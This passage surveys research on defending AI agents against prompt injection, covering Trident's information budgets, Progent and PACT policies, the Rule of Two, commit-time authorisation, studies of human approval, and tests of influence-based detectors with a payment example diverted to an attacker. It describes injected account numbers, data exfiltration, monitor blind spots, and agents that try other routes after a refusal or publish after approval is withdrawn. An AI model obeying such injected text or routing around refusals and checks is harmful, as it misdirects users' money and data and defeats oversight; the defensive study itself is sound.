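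### Trident: let a few bits through

*Trident* addresses tasks like the caterer's, in which outside text has to decide part of the plan. The system divides the work among three models, each with different access:

- The planner chooses the actions. It sees the user's request but never the raw text of an untrusted email or web page.
- The data model reads untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools, and it starts with an empty memory each time.
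- The policy model writes the rules for the task. It sees the user's request, the administrator's standing rules and the descriptions of the tools, and it finishes before the agent opens the email.

A reference monitor, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, checks every output of the three models before it takes effect. The guarantees concern only the monitor, so they don't depend on the models behaving well. The policy model has to be separate because the planner's requests may reflect something an attacker wrote, and letting those requests shape the rules would let the attacker shape them too.

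In the caterer task, the planner receives the email as a handle, which is a name for text it cannot see. It sends the data model a form with four questions. The first two are whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors in the company's records sent it. Each has a short, fixed list of possible answers, so the planner may see the results. The other two are for the amount and a draft reply. These answers could contain almost anything, so the monitor stores them and gives the planner only handles.

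The planner then looks up the vendor in the company's records, which the administrator has declared trusted, and finds the account. It proposes a payment to this account, using the handle for the amount. The monitor looks up the stored amount and allows the payment if it is $5,000 or less.

Both injected lines fail. The attacker's account number can reach a payment only as an untrusted handle, and the rules accept only an account from a vendor's record. The outside address is neither Jane's nor a vendor's contact on file, so the monitor also blocks the agent from sending the attendee list there.

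The monitor enforces rules at three levels. The administrator's standing rules apply to every task, and even the user cannot override them. For the current task, the policy model sets an overall limit, which here allows one payment, and writes narrower rules for what the agent may do at each moment. Some of those rules contain a blank, such as the account to pay, which the monitor later fills in from a trusted record. If a call passes the standing rules but breaks the task's own rules, as a second payment to the same vendor for a small damage fee would, the monitor asks the user.

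Trident labels stored values as trusted or untrusted, much as FIDES does, but it avoids label creep because the planner's decisions do not inherit the labels. Instead, the monitor keeps a running total of how much information the planner has received from untrusted sources. FIDES can treat a single yes-or-no answer as harmless but does not add up the answers over a task, even though twenty of them could distinguish about a million cases.

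### Counting what an attacker can choose

The administrator gives each task two budgets, measured in bits. The influence budget, $\beta$, covers answers that the planner sees. A question with $n$ possible answers uses $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes-or-no question uses one bit and a choice among three vendors uses about 1.58. An answer behind a handle uses none. The feedback budget, $\sigma$, covers signals that an attacker might trigger, such as a failed query or a refused tool call, and each uses one bit. The number of bits deducted is the same whatever the answer turns out to be. If too little budget remains to report the result of an action, the monitor does not carry out the action.

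*Trident* then defines an observable trace, which records what the planner proposed, the replies it received, the calls that ran and how the run ended. The trace omits whatever is behind the handles. The paper proves that, with the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's approvals all held fixed,

$$\text{number of possible traces} \leq \lfloor 2^{\beta+\sigma} \rfloor$$

This holds whatever the attacker writes. In the proof, a run is a path through a tree that branches each time the planner receives a reply that uses up bits. A reply that uses $c$ bits has at most $2^c$ possible values. If $r$ bits remain before that reply, each branch has $r-c$ bits left and, by the same argument applied further down the tree, leads to at most $2^{r-c}$ endings. The total is at most $2^c \times 2^{r-c} = 2^r$. At the start of the task, $r$ is $\beta + \sigma$.

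With $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, an attacker can choose among at most $2^4 = 16$ traces. In the caterer task the true number is seven, because the form can either fail or return one of two answers about the invoice combined with one of three vendors. The form's two visible answers use $1 + 1.58 = 2.58$ bits of influence, and the signal that the form succeeded or failed uses the one bit of feedback.

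These budgets are too small to finish the job, however. Reporting whether the payment went through takes a second bit of feedback, so the monitor would refuse to make the payment at all. The paper's own example therefore uses $\sigma = 2$, which raises the limit to 32. The run has ten possible endings:

- The form fails, which is one ending.
- The form finds no invoice and names one of three vendors, which makes three.
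- The form finds an invoice from one of three vendors, and the payment succeeds or fails, which makes six.

When both budgets are zero, every attacker input produces the same trace, so the agent's plan satisfies noninterference. The budgets therefore measure how far a task departs from noninterference. Trident's proofs, which were checked in the Lean proof assistant, assume that tools correctly report what they read and change, and that no attacker can write to a source the administrator has declared trusted.

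The theorem also helps investigate incidents. Once the random choices and approvals are fixed, the trusted inputs and the replies that count toward the influence limit fully determine the trace. Someone investigating a suspicious payment could therefore compare a short list of replies with the email instead of guessing which of its sentences influenced the planner.

### What the bound leaves open

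A small number of possible traces can still include a harmful one. The attacker's text could make the data model name the wrong vendor, and the agent would then pay a company that had sent no invoice. This is one of the ten endings above, and the standing rules allow it because all three vendors are on file. The bound limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, and the rules have to exclude any that are too damaging.

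The count also leaves out the values that the handles refer to. If an attacker changes the invoice from $200 to $4,900, the trace stays the same because it contains only the handle for the amount, and the $5,000 limit is the only protection. The trace also stays the same if an attacker changes the wording of a reply the data model drafted.

A false statement can decide the outcome even if it uses up only one bit. In one of the paper's tests, the user has offers from two suppliers and wants the cheapest that can arrive by 10 October. The first supplier charges 74.20 and promises delivery on 9 October, and the second charges 51.00 but cannot deliver until 14 October. An attacker's note in the first offer gave a different account for payment. In all three runs, Trident paid the first supplier's usual account, while an undefended agent paid the attacker.

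But if the second supplier had lied about its delivery date, one answer would have changed from no to yes, and the agent would presumably have paid that supplier. Trident does not check whether statements are true. Its bound also treats the user's approvals as fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who persuades the user to approve something.

### Tests on tasks that depend on outside text

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to base its plan on what it reads, so a defence that fixes the plan in advance can do fairly well on that benchmark. Trident's developers therefore wrote a benchmark of 45 tasks called ReplanInject. In 22 tasks, the user names the action and the agent uses the text to check a condition or make a choice. In 18, the text determines which actions to take, as the caterer's email does. Everything depends on the text in three tasks, and nothing does in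 the other two. Each task is run with two possible attacker goals and four styles of injection, for a total of 360 attacked runs.

The developers compared Trident with CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, in which a language model writes the agent's permissions from the user's request and updates them as tool results arrive. They counted successful attacks twice, once assuming that the user approves every request and once assuming that the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. Each table cell gives the GPT-4.1 result first and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result second.

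| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, user approves everything | Attack success, user rejects the attacker's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 59% | 68%, 13% | no requests |
| CaMeL | 10%, 9% | 0%, 0% | no requests |
| FIDES | 5%, 3% | 0.1%, 0% | no requests |
| FIDES with approvals | 37%, 75% | 6.5%, 6.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Progent | 35%, 56% | 33%, 7% | 12%, 6% |
| Trident | 54%, 64% | 4.1%, 3.4% | 0%, 0% |

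With two open models added, Trident completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack. CaMeL and FIDES stopped almost every attack but completed few tasks. In 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task 116 times. In 574 runs, it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent completed more tasks, but it used tool results to update the agent's permissions, so an injection could widen them.

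FIDES with approvals did better than Trident on Sonnet 4.5. However, its planner had read free text from untrusted sources in 90% of those runs, and after such a read the user's approval was the only protection. It also asked for approval more often, about 1.5 times per attacked run compared with 1.2 for Trident. Trident's zeros also depend on an ideal user. Fewer than 9% of its requests on the benchmark showed the attacker's action, and a user who has approved many harmless requests may not notice a harmful one.

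Trident kept the attacker's words away from the planner. An undefended model typically received about 380 of the 428 characters in an injection. Trident's planner never received a matching piece longer than 46 characters, and every match of 24 characters or more also appeared in a run without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

Most of Trident's failures had little to do with this restriction. The developers read the records of 48 failed runs and found only one that needed text the planner could not see. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the data model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too soon. Trident did worst on the 18 tasks in which the text determines the actions, completing 22% to 41% of them under attack. These tasks also accounted for 148 of the 175 attacks that succeeded when the user approved everything, because the attacker's request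 looked like another item on the list.

The comparison comes from Trident's developers, who also wrote the benchmark, the injections and the standing rules. The rules seem to have mattered little, since GPT-4.1 still completed 52.5% of attacked runs with generic ones. The developers deliberately avoided the newest models, which resist such injections too well for a defence to show any benefit. Even Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo without a defence. A later section covers attacks designed against Trident.

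On AgentDojo, Trident's advantage was smaller, and it more clearly reduced the number of tasks completed. Without an attack, GPT-4.1 completed 68% of tasks with Trident and 82.5% without it. In the same tests, FIDES without approvals completed only 26%, less than Costa and colleagues had measured in any of the four settings with the older GPT-4o. Results for these systems therefore also depend heavily on the implementation and the policy. On ReplanInject, a run with Trident cost between 10 and 24 cents, compared with at most 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

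The budgets are the most original part of the design, but they played no role in these results because the developers set them too high to take effect. The security came from the hidden text, the rules and the user's approvals. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even budgets of 19 and 5 bits would allow almost 17 million traces, far more than 16.

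The developers also estimated the effect of limiting each budget to 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack would have fallen from 54% to 49%, and attack success with every request approved from 4.1% to 3.1%. For the other three models, attack success would have dropped to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the share of tasks completed would have fallen by 8 to 15 percentage points. Budgets of that size permit $2^{64}$ traces, so any protection would have come from cutting off unusually long exchanges. To reduce the possible outcomes to a number that a person could check, an administrator would have to design each task around a handful of questions, as in the caterer example.

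## View four: check what the user authorised and contain the damage

Trident relies partly on rules and the user's approvals, and some security specialists would put most of the effort there. They assume that attackers will sometimes manipulate the model, and consider what the agent could do then. Ordinary software can check a proposed payment against a rule and reach the same answer every time, whatever led the model to propose it. If the rule is right, the system stays safe even when attackers have manipulated the model.

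### Why there may be no cure

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an argument for this view, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database to run. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's entry as data, separately from the command.

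A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could fix the compiler that overwrote the billing file, but prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Designers should assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do, and restrict those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

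Newer models resist far more attacks than older ones. But a low failure rate gives less protection against an attacker than against accidents, because the attacker can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a guard that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

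The AI industry has partly accepted this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, advises developers not to rely on detection alone. It recommends limiting tools and actions from outside the agent's reasoning, so that nothing in the context can override the limits. It still recommends classifiers as a supplement, because fixed limits alone may make an agent less useful than users want.

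A password or access key doesn't set such limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. The older principle of least privilege requires that a program have only the permissions its task needs.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this principle into a test that a developer can apply before building anything. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

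- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a spam email containing instructions to forward the user's private messages. The developer can stop this attack by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, denying it access to private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients. EchoLeak depended on Copilot reading a stranger's email, having access to internal files and being able to trigger a request to an outside server.

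An agent can sometimes switch between combinations. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. It then can't send out what it reads in those systems, although the web text is still in its context.

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge what a piece of text means, but it is coarse. To pay Alice, the agent has to read a bank record that a stranger may have written to, use the user's account and move money. It therefore has all three properties, and a person has to confirm the payment. Restricting the agent to trusted senders can still let in untrusted text, because a trusted manager can forward a caterer's email. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background tasks that nobody is available to approve, and that users may confirm a warning without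 reading it.

### A rule for the transfer to Alice

More detailed rules can cover individual actions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and can specify what happens to a blocked call. The system applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

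A rule for the transfer might look like this, with an invented account number and limit:

```
allow send_money
when { recipient == "ALICE-1234" and amount <= 200 }
fallback return "This payment is not allowed."
```

If this is the only rule, it gives these results:

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay Alice $150 | Allowed |
| Pay Mallory $150 | Blocked, because the recipient is different |
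| Pay Alice $5,000 | Blocked, because the amount is too high |
| Email a private file to Mallory | Blocked, because no rule allows email |
| Pay Alice $150 a second time | Allowed |

The rule stops Mallory's attack without checking why the agent proposed it. It allows the second payment to Alice because its conditions cover only the arguments of the current call.

The difficulty is to get Alice's account number into the rule. The user gave only her name, so the number arrives with the lookup result, which is also where the attacker's text is. Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request alone and propose changes as tool results come in. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

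$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. A solver, software that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison exactly. An attacker who fools the model that writes the policies still can't add a permission without someone's approval.

That guarantee doesn't determine who gets paid. Suppose the first policy allows a payment of up to $200 to anyone, because Alice's number is still unknown. Limiting the recipient to either Alice's account or Mallory's would narrow the policy, so if the planted text leads the policy model to choose Mallory's number, the solver will accept it automatically. If the first policy instead allows no payments, adding either number expands it, and the user has to recognise which account belongs to Alice.

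On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving utility, even though the testers approved every expansion automatically. The first policy, without later changes, reduced it to 2.5%. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. But this result takes for granted much of what is hard in Mallory's case, because Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious recipient.

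The low share of expansions also reflects the benchmark, since most AgentDojo tasks state what the user wants at the start. On Trident's benchmark, where outside text often determines the plan, Progent let through a much larger share of the attacks on GPT-4.1.

### Tying each argument to a source

A rule can specify where a value must come from, so nobody has to know the value in advance. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system built on this idea, which gives each argument in a tool call a role. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page may supply the body of the email, whose role is content, but not the recipient, whose role is target. A policy that treats the whole call as trusted or untrusted has to allow both or block both.

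PACT tracks the sources of each value and ranks them by trust. As in FIDES, a value made from several others is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. Just before the call runs, PACT compares each argument's trust with the minimum for its role.

If a payment's recipient must come from the user, this check rejects Alice's looked-up number as well as Mallory's. PACT addresses this with a trusted procedure that certifies a particular value for a particular role. The bank's payee directory could be used here, as long as strangers can't write to it.

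PACT made no errors on small diagnostic tests when the correct roles and sources were supplied by hand. On AgentDojo, where it had to infer them, it stopped every attack on the three strongest models, which completed 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL. On 20 real tools, its automatic methods correctly identified 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources. Its guarantee does not cover harmful text in an argument that outside content is allowed to fill, or attacks that lead the agent to call a dangerous tool with trusted values.

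*PACE* (2026) also records the origin of each argument separately. It turns the user's authenticated request into a permission with limits on its purpose, arguments, budget and duration.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, also asks whether the action should happen at all. Before a call runs, the system requires authority for each protected argument, for the exact effect and for acting at that moment. For example, the agent may use the log from a failed software test to identify the file to repair, but not to select a database tool, mark a change as approved or start a second attempt. Each permit works only once, so paying Alice twice would take two permits.

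This system tracks influence as well as copied text. If an attacker's words led the model to choose a tool, it treats that choice as untrusted, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. To keep such influence out, the software can stop an open model from attending to untrusted text while it writes a protected argument. With a commercial model, a separate call writes the argument from approved inputs only. A strict check on authority therefore uses the methods of view three.

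In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 failed: 73 because the software couldn't read the model's output, 61 because the proposed effect had no authorisation, and 35 because the authorised action didn't complete the task. The rules took considerable work, covering 149 arguments and other fields across 24 kinds of action. A first audit found 18 problems, including approvals that the system accepted in ordinary language, and the guarantee depends on people finding such mistakes.

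### Checking again just before the effect

Even a correct approval can go out of date while the agent works. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script.

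The proposed remedy, commit-time authorisation, repeats the check when an effect becomes permanent. The service that carries out the action confirms that the approval is still in force, that the facts behind it still hold and that it covers this exact action. The check and the change happen in one indivisible operation, so no one can withdraw the approval between them.

One approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a customer's support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and its owner gives approval 4 for the new version but then withdraws it. A careless check might find one approval still in force (number 3) and another that names the current version (number 4), and let the change through. If $J$ stands for an approval and $s$ for a condition, the check needs

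$$\exists J\, \forall s:\ J \text{ meets } s \qquad \text{and not merely} \qquad \forall s\, \exists J:\ J \text{ meets } s$$

In tests with coding agents, an ordinary service applied all 12 changes whose approval the testers had withdrawn, and the protected service applied none. In 11 of 12 cases where nobody had told the agent about the withdrawal, the agent then published its work to a test site it was still allowed to use. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

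This protects the link between an approval and an action, but doesn't ensure that the approval was wise. If the user approves a payment to Mallory's account believing it is Alice's, every condition still holds. Santos-Grueiro also excludes facts missing from the policy and actions that reach a service by another route.

### What people approve

The Rule of Two, Progent and Trident all send difficult cases to a person, so their protection depends on how well people judge them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 excessive ones, or 40.3%. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport about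 a flight, 35% of requests to read private messages and 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling.

A second group began by writing standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. As a result, they still made most decisions at the moment of action, when they approved 67% of the excessive requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

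None of these actions came from an attacker, and some were arguably helpful, so approving them wasn't always a mistake. The study measured whether people hold an agent to its task, not whether they can spot an attack. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Still, an attacker could choose a request that looks as harmless as a call to the airport.

Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show why this difference exists. One possible reason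 is that heavy users hear of more incidents and also face more approval requests.

Some of the fault lies in the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm involving agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for instance, doesn't show what the script will do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and growing less careful over time. They also noted that an agent may try another way after a refusal, so refusing one command doesn't always prevent the action the user objected to.

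The request to pay Alice has a similar weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A user who sees only an amount and an account number can't tell Alice's account from Mallory's. The request would be more useful if it showed where the account number came from, which requires the kind of record that an influence check produces.

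Designers can also make agents ask users for approval less often. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requests which users passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. A correctly configured sandbox can limit the damage from a command that nobody has reviewed.

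### Harmful choices within the rules

Some attacks can succeed without breaking a rule. If a user lets an agent choose a software package, a rule that allows it to install one will permit either connreef or poolwarden, even though poolwarden's publisher lied about its competitor. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop an attacker from steering the agent towards one of several valid options.

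They removed two such tasks, in which an attacker promotes a particular hotel, from their AgentDojo tests. They argue that an attacker who controls the source could falsify the hotel's details, and even a person couldn't tell. That is fair if the attacker controls the whole listing. But someone who can add only one review to 50 honest ones has little influence over a careful reader. If planted text in that review can determine the agent's choice, the manipulation gives the attacker more influence than false information alone would.

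Rules also work poorly when an agent can learn what a task requires only from the material it reads. Progent gives the example of a request to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, nobody knows whether it will need to read other messages or post to Slack. A rule that allows every likely action leaves room for an attacker. If the rule allows only opening the email, the work stops until somebody expands the rule, and the reasons for expanding it come from untrusted text.

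Even short requests raise this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue in a software project and then to summarise the same issue. The first request needs permission to write, and the second needs only permission to read. Clearing the agent's context before writing the second policy is safe but discards useful work, while keeping the context means writing the policy with untrusted text present. The Frontier Model Forum's open research questions include permissions that are granted only when a task needs them and end straight afterwards. These permissions would be awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

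### When a limited loss is acceptable

Supporters of this view can reply that security doesn't have to prevent every bad decision. If an agent may make one payment of at most $200, a manipulated agent can lose at most $200 by paying the wrong person. A limit like that would have greatly reduced the loss from the Grok-linked wallet, which was reportedly at least US$150,000. An organisation that knows its maximum loss can plan for it and decide in advance whether the agent is useful enough to justify the risk.

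The reply is strongest for money and for changes that someone can undo. It is weaker for secrets, because one leaked credential can lead to much larger harm, as happened in the breach at Cline. A limit on each task doesn't limit the total loss. If the same planted text reaches 10,000 users and works on 1% of them, a $200 limit still allows losses of $20,000, so the operator also needs a limit across users, or monitoring that can detect the pattern.

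After such an attack, the operator would also have to decide whom to refund. The permission log would show only that each payment was within the rules, so the operator couldn't tell from it whether the user had chosen the recipient or the agent had done so because of planted text.

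## Does a measure of influence separate legitimate use of information from an attack?

An influence score could help an operator decide whom to refund only if hijacked payments score differently from payments that properly depended on outside information. Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether they do, because the outside text, the agent's action and the user's authorisation can all change at once between a clean run and an attacked one. Any of these could change the score. Ahad and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and Mallory, built test cases that separate these causes.

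### The same payment with the account number from two sources

The experiment uses 24 cases, six for each of four kinds of action: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to Slack and adding someone to a calendar event. In one version of a case, the user's request contains a value that the action needs, such as Alice's account number. In another, a legitimate tool returns that value. The action, its effect and the user's permission are the same in both versions. A third version uses the same function but changes the protected detail, for example so that the money goes to Mallory.

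They tested CausalArmor's attribution scores as a single number, the support that the user's request gives to an action minus the support from the outside passage. A lower number means the action depends more on outside text, which CausalArmor treats as more like an attack.

Ahad and colleagues rebuilt this score without the developers' code, so their version may differ from Google's. When they ran it as a defence on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.4% of 949 attacks succeeded, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported at most 0.62%.

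Moving the account number from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models used to calculate it. The average fall was 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B. With Llama, the 1.18 consisted of a 0.43 fall in support from the user's request and a 0.75 rise in support from the tool. Almost all the change came from the account number itself. The score therefore measured influence correctly, since the agent now got the number from the tool, but the payment was no less legitimate than before.

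The score did respond to real violations. The unauthorised action scored lower than the authorised one with a tool-supplied value, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the harmless change of source moved the score by an average of 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma, which was more than the loss of authorisation did. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

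### Why a threshold does not solve the problem

On average, the score ranks the three versions sensibly. The payment with the user's own number looks safest, the payment with the looked-up number comes next, and the payment to Mallory looks worst. The large gap between the first two would not matter if a threshold could separate the second from the third. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold, but the cases vary too much for any single one to do this. The table compares CausalArmor's default threshold of zero with the best threshold that flags no harmless case.

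| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama | No harmless case flagged | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma | Zero | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma | No harmless case flagged | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The 48 actions come from the same 24 cases, so they are not independent trials. Still, an operator who wanted no false alarms would miss 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

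These figures look much worse than CausalArmor's results on AgentDojo, and the kind of attack probably explains part of the difference. Many AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request, so the request gives the planted action little support. Here the user asked for a payment, so the request supports paying Mallory almost as well as paying Alice.

A false flag also does less harm in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks the call, because cleaning the flagged passage should leave the account number in place. In a check of 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed defence activated on 18, and cleaning took an average of 2.4 seconds each time. Ahad and colleagues did not measure whether any of those tasks then failed.

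In ordinary work, agents often act on values they have looked up. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 consequential decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request outweighed the outside text in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, and the true difference could be anywhere from 16 to 94 percentage points.

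### AgentWatcher: let a model read the influential text

An influence score doesn't show what instructions a passage contains, so another approach is to find the influential text and have a language model judge it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights to pick out the three stretches of outside text that an action drew on most, each about 210 tokens long. A second model then reads those stretches together with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. In the paper's own AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, at most 1% of attacks succeeded, and utility without an attack fell from 73% to 71%.

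Ahad and colleagues ran AgentWatcher on their 24 cases. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones, a much better separation than any threshold gave. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged every action, authorised or not. For example, it stopped an agent that had read an order to pay Mallory but was about to pay Alice, as the user wanted.

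AgentWatcher's instructions probably explain this. One rule exempts outside instructions that lead to an action the task needs, which would help when the text agrees with the user. But the model must also report any injected text it finds "even if the response correctly fulfills the target task", so there is always something to report when the text conflicts with the user's request. AgentWatcher therefore detects exposure to an injection, as the probes on hidden states do, even though it starts from a measure of influence.

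That would be a useful warning if the system only displayed it, but in the setup that Ahad and colleagues tested, a flag cancels the pending call and removes earlier tool results from the agent's context. On a separate set of 200 attacked inputs, turning AgentWatcher on cut attack success from 16% to zero but cut utility from 60% to 28%. This doesn't contradict the 71% utility that Wang, Zou and colleagues reported, because they measured it only on tasks with no attack.

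### AttriGuard: most unauthorised calls missed the stricter check

AttriGuard, which replays a decision with the outside text rewritten, should allow decisions that legitimately depend on information. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The unauthorised rate was 10.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 36.3 points lower to 14.6 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, the data don't show that AttriGuard tends to block either kind more often.

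The two stages of the check behaved very differently:

| Stage | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at once because the replay made the same call | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Went to a language model for review | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked by that review | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |

The reviewing model was stricter with unauthorised actions, but more than half of those actions passed without reaching it because the replay had proposed the same unauthorised call. The rewritten text may still have steered the replay, though Ahad and colleagues did not establish this. The reviewing model also rejected two-thirds of the authorised calls it reviewed, so better routing alone would not have made the system accurate.

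### What happened when the agents kept running

Blocking a call doesn't end the task, because the agent can try something else. Ahad and colleagues therefore let agents finish 14 natural tasks with AttriGuard on and off, five times in each condition, for 420 runs. They recorded whether the attacker's chosen effect occurred and whether the one the user had authorised did. Each cell in the table is out of 70 runs.

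| Outside text | Unauthorised effect, off | Unauthorised effect, on | Authorised effect, off | Authorised effect, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0 | 0 | 41 | 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 | 0 | 60 | 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 | 2 | 38 | 47 |

The study's best evidence for influence checks comes from AttriGuard's results under conflict. Unauthorised effects fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%, and the interval for that reduction excludes zero. Authorised effects rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, although the interval for that change, from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 38.6, includes zero. Before the runs, Ahad and colleagues had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorised effects more when the text conflicted than when it agreed, but the difference was significant in the opposite direction.

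AttriGuard can block many legitimate calls and still leave users no worse off if it also stops enough attacks. Under conflict, it blocked 13 attempts at the attacker's action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine legitimate attempts, and all nine runs ended without the authorised effect. The balance depends on how often an attack is present. In the runs with no conflicting text, AttriGuard had nothing to prevent, and authorised effects fell by six and eight runs.

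The results were also affected by a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard, which skipped the check on the agent's next set of calls after some of its own interventions. Of 168 consequential calls in the defended runs, 18 went unchecked. Fifteen did what the user had authorised, and two produced the attacker's effect. Only two defended runs ended with that effect, so the fault may account for both. A small repair restored the check, which suggests the method could do somewhat better than 2.9%. Ahad and colleagues reported the fault to the developers and do not claim that other versions have it.

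Ordinary task scores would have hidden some of these differences, because in 13 of the 420 runs the benchmark counted the task as complete even though the authorised effect was not preserved. A test of influence checks therefore has to record the payment itself, including who received it.

### How much 24 cases can establish

Ahad and colleagues chose their cases so that one value could move between sources without changing anything else. This isolates the cause of the shift but doesn't show how often false alarms occur in real use. For the score comparison, they wrote the unauthorised actions themselves, rather than using actions an agent had chosen, and measured how strongly the context supported them. The live runs used only 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting message, which nobody had adapted to defeat AttriGuard.

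The score shifted in all 24 cases, as expected, because any measure of dependence on a tool should rise when an action depends more on that tool. Larger tests are unlikely to reverse this result. The claim that a harmless change moves the score farther than a violation is weaker, especially since this happened in only 14 of 24 cases for Gemma. That claim also applies to only one kind of score. AttriGuard estimates something closer to steering, and its failures came from the replay and the review.

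Checks on where a value came from face a similar difficulty. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *ROPE* that the information an agent needs often arrives through the same channels an attacker can use. They also distinguish whether content is genuine from whether the user asked the agent to act on it. For example, a cryptographic signature can prove that an advertisement is genuine, but not that the user wanted the agent to follow it.

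### Influence as a reason to look more closely

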